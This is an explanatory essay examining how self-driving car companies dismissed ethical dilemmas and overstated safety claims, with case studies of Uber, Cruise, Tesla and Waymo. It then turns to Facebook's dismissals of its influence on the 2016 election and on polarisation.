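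Like carmakers, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thought that the trolley problem had received too much attention. He wrote that "extreme situations are a distraction". Even *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, a study of people's answers to such dilemmas, acknowledges that the scenarios "largely exaggerate" the moral decisions that self-driving cars will face in everyday use.

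Besides rarity, a common objection is that the scenarios assume too much knowledge. A real car's software may estimate a 90 percent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement and a 70 percent chance that she will step into the road. Nobody can know in advance which crash will be fatal. Another objection is that the scenarios seem to require a car that is both in control and out of control, since its software can select a victim but cannot stop the car in time. This is less convincing, because a car can still steer when it is too close to stop. The bridge example is such a case, and it does not require certainty about who will die.

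Himmelreich calls extreme cases a distraction for a very different reason than carmakers do. He argues that the hard questions arise in mundane situations, such as how cars should behave at crosswalks. These questions affect everyone in a city, so the city or society has to balance competing interests and agree on the answers. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* also urges ethicists to move beyond "sacrificial dilemmas" and study the judgement needed in ordinary traffic. Someone who accepts these arguments should want companies to discuss more ethical questions than they do now.

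*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) developed this point in the most detail. Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, thought the trolley problem was useful for testing a proposed rule. For example, if a car programmed always to minimise injury had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find it unfair to penalise a rider for taking precautions. But Goodall worried that critics could point out that the scenario was far-fetched and conclude that all research on the ethics of self-driving cars was a waste of time.

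Goodall's alternative starts from the fact that ordinary driving distributes risk among people. Suppose a self-driving car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. A patent awarded to Google describes a vehicle in this position moving slightly away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a collision with the small car would be less severe. This may well reduce total harm, but it also shifts some risk from the truck's driver to the small car's driver, who has not agreed to it.

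The shift is tiny on any one trip. But if it added just one collision with a small car per 100 million miles (an invented figure), a fleet that did all of America's driving would have about 33,000 more such collisions a year. The shift might also prevent a larger number of worse collisions with trucks, which could make it a good trade. Somebody still has to decide whether it is, and that decision matters even if neither driver faces a dramatic choice.

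Following distance raises the same issue. A car might leave extra room behind heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a crash, and less room behind light ones. This could lead to more collisions with small, cheap cars. If people on low incomes own most of those cars, a rule intended only to improve safety would put more of the risk on them. This is a question of fairness, which Martinho and colleagues did not find raised in any of the 86 company reports.

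Another Google patent shows how such judgements can enter a car's software. It describes a car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see better, but this carries small risks. The inventors multiply a number for how bad each event would be by its probability to get a penalty, which the software can compare with the value of a better view. These are some of their example figures, as Goodall reproduces them:

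| Event | How bad | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its camera's current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |

In this example, hitting a pedestrian counts as five times as bad as colliding with an oncoming vehicle. If the inventors had halved the figure for pedestrians, the car would accept twice the risk of hitting one for the same benefit. Engineers can measure how likely each outcome is, but not how bad it should be considered. Goodall cautions that the figures are only illustrations and that Google may never have used such a system. Still, they show engineers comparing harms to different people in a routine manoeuvre rather than an emergency.

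Goodall favours this method partly because it is transparent. After a crash, investigators could inspect the car's calculations, and the public could argue about the weights. Software that learns to drive from examples, without explicit weights, would be harder to check this way.

### The German rules of 2017

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its fourteen members included a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research and development. In its June 2017 report, the commission agreed with much of what carmakers had said (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). It said that manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, and that the technology for reliably predicting the results of a crash did not yet exist. But it also said that accidents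 could not be prevented completely, which made it "essential that decisions be taken when programming the software".

The commission therefore wrote rules for unavoidable crashes. Cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which rules out the preference for the young that the Moral Machine had found. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not, which on a natural reading means that a car may not mount the pavement and kill a bystander to save its passenger.

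The rules leave some cases undecided. The commission thought that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the circumstances to program an answer that is ethically beyond question. It is also unclear how a manufacturer could reduce the number of injuries without in some sense weighing victims against one another. However, the commission showed that a public body could make useful decisions about rare crashes before one happens. Its report helped lead to Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving.

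### How well the dismissals hold up

The companies made several claims, and some had better evidence than others. The claim that forced choices almost never happen is plausible, but Google's driving record in 2016 did little to support it. Techdirt reported that Google's cars had driven millions of miles. If they had driven two million without a forced choice, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, have been as high as one per 670,000 miles. At that rate, American traffic would produce about five million a year. Freewheeling gives a much lower hypothetical rate of one per 12 billion miles, which would still produce about 1,000 a year worldwide. At that rate, Google would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of meeting even one in two million miles.

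Self-driving cars have driven much further since then, and the best-known crashes of Uber, Cruise and Tesla cars did not involve a choice between victims. This is some evidence for the industry's view, but it does not show how often such choices arise, because a report that a car braked and struck a cyclist may not record whether it could have swerved. The claim about frequency will remain unsettled until investigators reconstruct many such crashes.

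Forced choices probably cause little harm in total compared with ordinary crashes. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, so 1,000 forced choices a year with one death each would account for less than 0.1 percent of those deaths. On these numbers, Chatham was right to put prevention first. Improving a car's ability to spot pedestrians at night would probably save far more lives than perfecting how it chooses which of two pedestrians to hit.

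Claims that engineering would eliminate the problem went too far. Slower speeds near parked cars and better sensors do prevent emergencies, including some that would otherwise have become dilemmas. But Toyota wrote that no automated system is likely to "prevent crashes entirely", and Nuro expected that it might have a collision at some point. Von Hugo also said that physics makes some situations impossible to prevent.

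The trolley problem can distract engineers from more important work and deserves little of their time, but a government deciding what cars may do to bystanders has a reason to consider it, as Germany's did. Carmakers had a weaker argument when they treated the dilemma's rarity as an answer to ethical questions in general. Every self-driving car has some rule for lane position and following distance, so the questions Goodall raised do not depend on rare events.

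### Do the dilemmas put people off driverless cars?

Critics of the trolley problem also worry that it frightens people away from a technology that could save their lives. Tolmeijer and colleagues tested something close to this in November 2021 with 406 people recruited online. Each participant judged eight dilemmas from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and about half had 15 seconds for each answer. Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, participants could say they had no preference, and did so in 19 percent of cases. In 62.5 percent, they wanted the car to swerve and spare the pedestrians. Time pressure made them slightly more likely to choose swerving, while the viewpoint made no clear difference.

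The participants then read six descriptions of self-driving cars and rated how likely they would be to use each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was about 0.55 after neutral technical information, 0.43 after information about crashes, and 0.69 after the researchers described the benefits and compared the crash figures with those of human drivers. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to use these cars depends heavily on how the facts are presented. However, all participants read the descriptions in the same order, so the order or the extra information may have caused some of the change.

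The experiment cannot show whether the dilemmas changed anyone's view of the cars, because every participant had seen them before rating the cars. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were reluctant to buy a car that might sacrifice them, but those people were responding to a particular rule, and the study had no comparison group that never saw a dilemma. *Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* notes that earlier research mostly studied which choice people consider right, and that relatively little is known about whether they would like, use or trust a car that faces such a choice. A direct test would show a dilemma to a random half of the participants and ask everyone the same questions about driverless cars. A third group could read the dilemma followed by an engineer's assurance that it will never happen, to test whether the industry's usual reply reassures people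 or makes them more suspicious.

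## What did the self-driving industry's safety claims leave out?

Self-driving car companies that preferred not to discuss whom a car should hit could talk instead about the people human drivers kill. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said in remarks published by the World Economic Forum (2016) that "a million people die every year in cars, from human error." Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, wrote in *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) that human error is involved in 94 percent of all crashes, and that this was why it was working on cars that "don't get tired or distracted".

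This argument assumes that human mistakes cause nearly all crashes, and that a machine would avoid those mistakes without adding many of its own.

### The 94 percent figure

The number comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Its investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally assigned each one a single "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events before a crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports that they assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of cases, the vehicle in 2 percent and the environment in 2 percent, with the rest unknown. The investigators did not inspect vehicles in detail, so they mostly caught visible faults such as bad tyres.

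NHTSA warned in the same document that a critical reason is not meant to be read as the cause of the crash or a finding of fault. For example, a driver on a wide, badly lit road might glance at the radio and hit a man walking to a bus stop. Investigators would record the driver's recognition error. A street lamp, a lower speed limit or a pedestrian crossing might also have saved the man, but the crash would still count toward the 94 percent.

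Stanford CIS (2013), discussing an earlier version of the figure, reported that several people at NHTSA deliberately avoided any mention of causation. But NHTSA's website later called it a "critical and tragic fact" that 94 percent of serious crashes are "due to human error", as Vice noted. The sentence appeared on a page about the benefits of automated vehicles.

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, called the statistic dangerous. She argued that it relieved everyone but drivers of responsibility for safety, and that this included the Department of Transportation, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) reported that NHTSA removed the statistic within days.

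Even if drivers did cause 94 percent of crashes, self-driving cars would not necessarily prevent that many. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) sorted the drivers' mistakes in the same survey by type. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reported in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that automation might prevent only about a third of crashes if the cars drive too much like people. A car that detects everything around it can still go too fast for the conditions. In NHTSA's figures, bad decisions such as speeding into a curve or misjudging a gap made up about a third of the drivers' errors, and the company decides how cautiously its cars behave in those situations.

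### Uber in Tempe

In December 2016 a self-driving Uber ran a red light in San Francisco with a human monitor at the wheel. Uber suspended the monitor, blamed human error and presented the incident as a reason to build self-driving cars (Worland, 2016, *Uber’s Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*). Two months later the *New York Times*, citing internal documents and two anonymous employees, reported that the car's mapping software had been at fault and that Uber's cars had missed at least six red lights (summarised in Morris, 2017, *Uber’s Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*).

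On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
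|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; car holds back from braking for one second |
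| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow down gradually |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road.

Uber deliberately included the one-second pause to stop the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist, and it expected the person in the driver's seat to handle real emergencies. If a crash was still avoidable after the pause, the car would brake. If not, the design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown, without hard braking to reduce the force of the impact, and the car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

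When asked about the trolley problem, engineers often answered that a self-driving car would simply brake. Uber built one that would not brake in some emergencies. In 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had room to stop, so this was not a dilemma with only bad options. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop from 44 mph, and it had detected her at more than twice that distance. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

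All this left the human operator as the main safeguard. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down towards her phone 23 times, including for most of the final six seconds. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. It told investigators that using one let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had simplified the second person's job of noting unusual events. Fortune (2018), citing the *New York Times*, reported that some employees had objected on safety grounds. Uber knew that operators might stop paying attention, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. But it rarely checked the cabin videos unless somebody reported a problem.

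The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". At the time, Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crash was the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

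A survey that assigned one critical reason to each crash could well have attributed Herzberg's death to the driver and counted it among the 94 percent. Yet Uber fixed much of what went wrong. It rewrote the software to allow for jaywalkers and to keep tracking people when their classification changed, removed the pause, and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

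### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to prosecutors (Local News Matters, 2024). The software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, Fortune (2024) reported. She survived.

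Some early news coverage blamed Cruise's car for the whole accident. According to Luu's summary of the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation into the company's response, Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting this. They truthfully told journalists and officials that another driver had started the crash, but left out important information about their own car. In particular, they did not tell regulators that it could run somebody over and then drive on with her trapped beneath it. For anyone deciding whether the rest of the fleet should stay on the road, this was more useful to know than who had started the crash.

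At meetings with officials on 3 October, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise acknowledged in its own account of the findings that its staff did not mention the dragging. They "remained silent", in the words of the law firm, quoted in OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some people at Cruise already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who were to brief the regulators.

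Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that Cruise had not intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. But ten months later Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Claims Journal (2024) reported. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). These were small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its California permit within weeks of the crash probably hurt Cruise more.

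### Tesla's product names

The dispute over Tesla has been mainly about its product names. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving can steer, brake and accelerate, and Tesla has told owners to watch the road and be ready to take over. But its website once described a system designed to make trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat. IIHS warns that supervising partial automation is monotonous, so attention drifts, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. A name that overstates what the system can do is likely to make these problems worse.

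In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his dropped phone. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the system. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

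The jury's decision to split the blame between the driver and Tesla fits the evidence better than blaming either one alone. The driver behaved recklessly, but Tesla had named the system, chosen its warnings, and decided where it would work.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had been misleading, but held off suspending the company's licences so that Tesla could correct the marketing. By then Tesla had added the word "Supervised" to Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it dropped the threatened suspension. Because a safe product can still have a misleading name, the department did not have to decide whether the cars crash more or less often than other cars.

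### Waymo's record

Waymo has the best evidence that driverless cars can reduce injuries, but it had little of it when it began citing the 94 percent figure. By early 2017 its cars had covered about 2.5 million miles with test drivers on board. It reported that drivers had to take over 124 times in California in 2016, or once every 5,100 miles.

Waymo's researchers have since published several peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. The largest, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Semafor's *Waymo’s driverless vehicles outperform humans on safety* (2025) reported that the study found 92 percent fewer pedestrian injuries, 82 percent fewer injuries to cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96 percent fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now publishes regular updates using similar methods. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles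 and had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected under its benchmark for human drivers.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169. A careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car ahead.

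Outsiders should check a company's account of its own safety, and IIHS did some of that checking in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas.

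| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction, all cities | 82% | 81% |
| Reduction, San Francisco only | 90% | 76% |

The two analyses find similar overall reductions, but their underlying rates differ by more than a factor of two. Waymo counts any alleged injury. It also raises the crash rate for human drivers to account for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues left out minor complaints of pain and compared Waymo with drivers across whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland. The similar overall results make it unlikely that Waymo's method created the benefit, but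 the difference between the two San Francisco results shows that the method affects its size.

Both analyses have limits. Neither covers freeways. Teoh and colleagues had to judge from short and often redacted descriptions whether a crash was serious enough to count. The Waymo was empty in nearly half of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its cars also have far fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, which happens whether or not anyone is on board. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than the record of sober, attentive drivers. The independent sample was also too small to support firm conclusions about some types of victim. It contained three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected from human drivers, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60 percent below the human rate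 to nearly four times that rate.

Deaths are even harder to assess. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatalities alone.

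Noah Goodall, the transport researcher who wanted to replace the trolley problem with risk management, has been broadly positive about Waymo's research. "They've been the best of the companies doing this," he said in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*. A later Understanding AI article, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, reviewed six months of serious crashes and found that Waymo's software was clearly not to blame in a large majority of them.

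### What an average cannot settle

The evidence supports the claim that, on ordinary streets in a few American cities, Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo expands later. They also say that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

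Crash rates leave out some hazards. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes the incident and notes that companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government. A patient could die because of a delay like this without it counting as a crash. The NTSB has also opened an investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A single crash barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles, but investigators may still find a fixable fault, as they did after the Tempe crash.

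A good average safety record would not have excused the other companies either. Cruise's report to NHTSA would still have been false if its cars had been twice as safe as human drivers, and nobody outside Cruise could have checked that comparison. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the researchers could count crashes for the other companies in the study but could not calculate their crash rates.

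## Was Facebook wrong to dismiss its influence on elections and polarisation?

Days after Donald Trump won the November 2016 US presidential election, an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, whether his site had distorted what voters knew. Invented news stories had spread on Facebook during the campaign, and some critics thought they had helped Trump win. In the transcript published by Poynter (2016), Zuckerberg replied that fake news was "a very small amount of the content" and that it was "a pretty crazy idea" to think it had influenced the election in any way. He said voters decide based on their own experience, and that people who blamed fake news showed a "profound lack of empathy" for Trump's supporters.

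In September 2017, Zuckerberg took back the word "crazy". "Calling that crazy was dismissive and I regret it," he wrote in a post (TheWrap, *Mark Zuckerberg Rejects Trump's Claim That Facebook Is 'Against Him'*). By then, investigators had found Russian campaigns to mislead American voters, and the press had reported that President Obama had warned him about the problem (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg explains post-election comments he now 'regrets'*, 2017). Zuckerberg still maintained that Facebook's broader impact, such as helping people to vote, had mattered far more than misinformation. A few days later, in a message for Yom Kippur, he asked forgiveness for the ways his work "was used to divide people" (Abramson, *'I Will Work to Do Better.' Mark Zuckerberg Apologizes for Facebook's Divisiveness*, 2017).

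Zuckerberg's apology also made his original remark sound more modest. In 2017 he recalled denying that misinformation had changed the outcome of the election, but in 2016 he had denied that it had any influence at all. A false story that persuaded 50 people would have influenced the election without changing the result.

Zuckerberg claimed that false stories were rare and that they had no effect, which are two of the four claims a dismissal can make. Facebook also denied for several months having evidence that Russians had bought election advertisements. The company was wrong about the Russian activity and gave a misleading impression of how many people false stories reached. The evidence that either the Russian activity or the false stories changed many votes is weak.

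### How far false stories spread

Zuckerberg supported his view by asking why there would be fake news on one side but not the other. There was some on both sides, but far more favoured Trump. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) collected 156 election stories that fact-checkers had judged false. Facebook users had shared the 115 pro-Trump stories 30 million times and the 41 pro-Clinton stories 7.6 million times. One story claiming that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump had more than a million shares.

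To find out how many people had noticed such stories, Allcott and Gentzkow surveyed 1,200 Americans after the election. About 15 percent recalled seeing each of 14 widely shared fake headlines. But about 14 percent recalled headlines that the researchers had made up for the survey, so most of these memories were probably mistaken. After correcting for this, they estimated that the average adult had seen and remembered about one fake story.

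In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler recorded the websites that 2,525 Americans visited in the last weeks of the campaign, rather than relying on their memory. They estimated that 44.3 percent of adults read at least one article on an untrustworthy site, and that such articles made up 5.9 percent of the average person's online news reading. The fifth of people with the most conservative news habits accounted for 62 percent of visits to these sites.

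Facebook played an important part in this. People had Facebook among the last few pages they opened before 15.1 percent of the articles they visited on untrustworthy sites, compared with 5.9 percent of those on ordinary news sites. Corrections rarely reached the same readers. Of 111 people who read a story that fact-checkers had rebutted, three also read the rebuttal.

Zuckerberg may still have been right that fake news was a very small share of everything on Facebook, since most posts have nothing to do with politics. But a small share of a very large total can reach many people. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's own data from 2020. Among volunteers whose feeds the researchers did not change, 0.76 percent of the items people saw came from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation.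 These volunteers saw an average of 267 items a day, including about two from such sources.

The problem seems to have shrunk after 2016. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated the web-tracking study with a list of untrustworthy sites more than three times as long. The share of Americans who visited at least one fell to 26.2 percent, and the share of visits that came through Facebook fell from 15.1 to 5.6 percent. Facebook had begun labelling false stories by then. Moore and colleagues could not establish whether the labelling caused the decline, but if it did, the critics Zuckerberg had dismissed were asking for something useful.

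### How many people the Russian posts reached

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. In July 2017 a Facebook spokesperson told CNN that the company had seen no evidence of Russians buying advertisements in connection with the election. In September Facebook announced that it had found such evidence.

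In early October 2017, Facebook said about 10 million people had seen the agency's advertisements, according to Talking Points Memo's *Reports Facebook estimates 126 million people saw Russian firm content*. By the end of the month, it was preparing to tell Congress that 126 million people might have seen the agency's unpaid posts.

The 126 million figure covers material that the agency's 120 pages posted between January 2015 and August 2017, so some of it appeared after the election, according to PBS's *AP report Russia posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users*. Facebook delivered the posts directly to the feeds of about 29 million people, and others could have received them through friends who shared them. Many of the 126 million may not have seen the posts, either because they didn't log in at the right time or because they scrolled past.

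Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) give more detailed figures for Twitter in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, which combined surveys of 1,496 American users with a record of the posts in their feeds. They estimated that Russian posts had appeared in the feeds of at least 32 million Americans in the eight months before the election, but 1 percent of users received 70 percent of these posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom were going to vote for Trump anyway, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

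### Did any of this change votes?

Allcott and Gentzkow estimated how persuasive fake news would have had to be to decide the election, though they did not say whether it had. Earlier research suggested that showing voters one more television advertisement shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story was about as persuasive as an advertisement, and the average adult remembered about one, fake news shifted vote shares by a few hundredths of a point. Trump won Wisconsin, one of the deciding states, by 0.77 points, so each remembered story would have needed to be at least 15 times as persuasive as an advertisement to account for his margin there.

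The comparison with advertising may understate the influence of fake stories, because a papal endorsement would be much more surprising than anything in a typical advertisement, and people may be influenced by headlines they later forget. It may also overstate their influence, because Allcott and Gentzkow counted stories that readers did not believe, and many of the readers already supported Trump.

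Eady and colleagues asked the same people about the candidates in April 2016 and again just before the election, then found out how they had voted. People who received more Russian posts were no more likely to move towards Trump. The best estimate was that the posts reduced his support by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The researchers also found no meaningful link between receiving the posts and people's views on eight campaign issues, or how far apart they thought the candidates were.

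The top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, so the study makes a decisive effect unlikely but does not quite rule it out. It also covered only Twitter and did not randomly assign people to see Russian posts. Eady and colleagues stress that their results do not apply to other forms of interference, such as hacking. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler could rule out only very large effects of untrustworthy websites on turnout and vote choice.

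None of these studies could detect a very small effect, but one might have been enough to decide the election, because Trump's combined lead in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin was under 80,000 votes. Zuckerberg therefore had no basis for ruling out any influence. Critics also had little basis for saying that fake news elected Trump, since dozens of other influences on the campaign could each have shifted as many votes.

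### The 2020 election experiments

In the same interview, Zuckerberg said that Facebook's research suggested filter bubbles were not "really a problem". A filter bubble is a feed that shows people little except views they already hold. He argued that nearly everyone has some friends with different politics, and that people mostly narrow their own reading by not clicking on what those friends post.

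Nyhan and colleagues later found that in 2020 the median American Facebook user received 50.4 percent of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. About a fifth of users received more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. So Zuckerberg was right that few people saw content only from their own side, but most saw far more from their own side than from the other.

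To learn whether such feeds divide people, academics worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to alter the feeds of consenting users for about three months around the 2020 election. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feed for half of the 23,377 people in their experiment. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithm, which picks posts it predicts a user will want to see, with a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). A third team removed reshared posts (described in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*).

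| Change to the feed | What people saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources moved down | Like-minded content fell from 54% to 36% of the feed | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Newest posts first | More political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| Reshared posts removed | Less political news | No detectable change |

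Nyhan and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the first experiment's eight measures, which included dislike of the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Participants also partly resisted the change. They saw fewer posts from their own side but were more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see.

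Meta funded the research and 12 of its employees co-authored the paper on newest-first feeds, according to University College Dublin, where one of the paper's later critics works. However, the academics took no money from the company. They published their analysis plans before they had the data, and Meta had no right to block a result.

### The dispute over the results

The journal *Science* published three of the project's papers in July 2023 under the cover line "Wired to Split", which implied that the platforms were dividing people. Meta objected to the cover line, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the research added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. The experiments gave the cover line little support, since none of them made people less polarised by changing the feed. But Clegg's statement also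 went further than the results, because the researchers had tested three changes for three months among people who had already been using Facebook, often for years.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more technical criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that the paper on newest-first feeds had not accounted for emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's algorithm after the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The researchers had compared the newest-first feed with Facebook's usual algorithm, but the changes were in effect for part of the experiment. If the changes temporarily made the algorithm better at filtering out misinformation, the comparison would make the everyday algorithm look better than it was.

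*Science* published the criticism together with an editorial and a letter from the original authors, according to Courthouse News. The editorial said the emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions. This was awkward for Meta, which had cited the paper in its defence, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. An article from LSE says the authors did not know about the measures when they wrote the paper, but some of them probably did, since several worked for Meta and newspapers had reported on the measures in 2020.

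The journal did not retract the paper, and it did not need to, because the researchers assigned people to the two feeds at random. The comparison is still a fair test of the algorithm Facebook was running that autumn, but it is weaker evidence about the algorithm in an ordinary month. The episode also showed that Meta could reduce misinformation when it chose to. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, suggested in UCD's statement that platforms may lack a financial reason to do so.

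### Newer experiments on X

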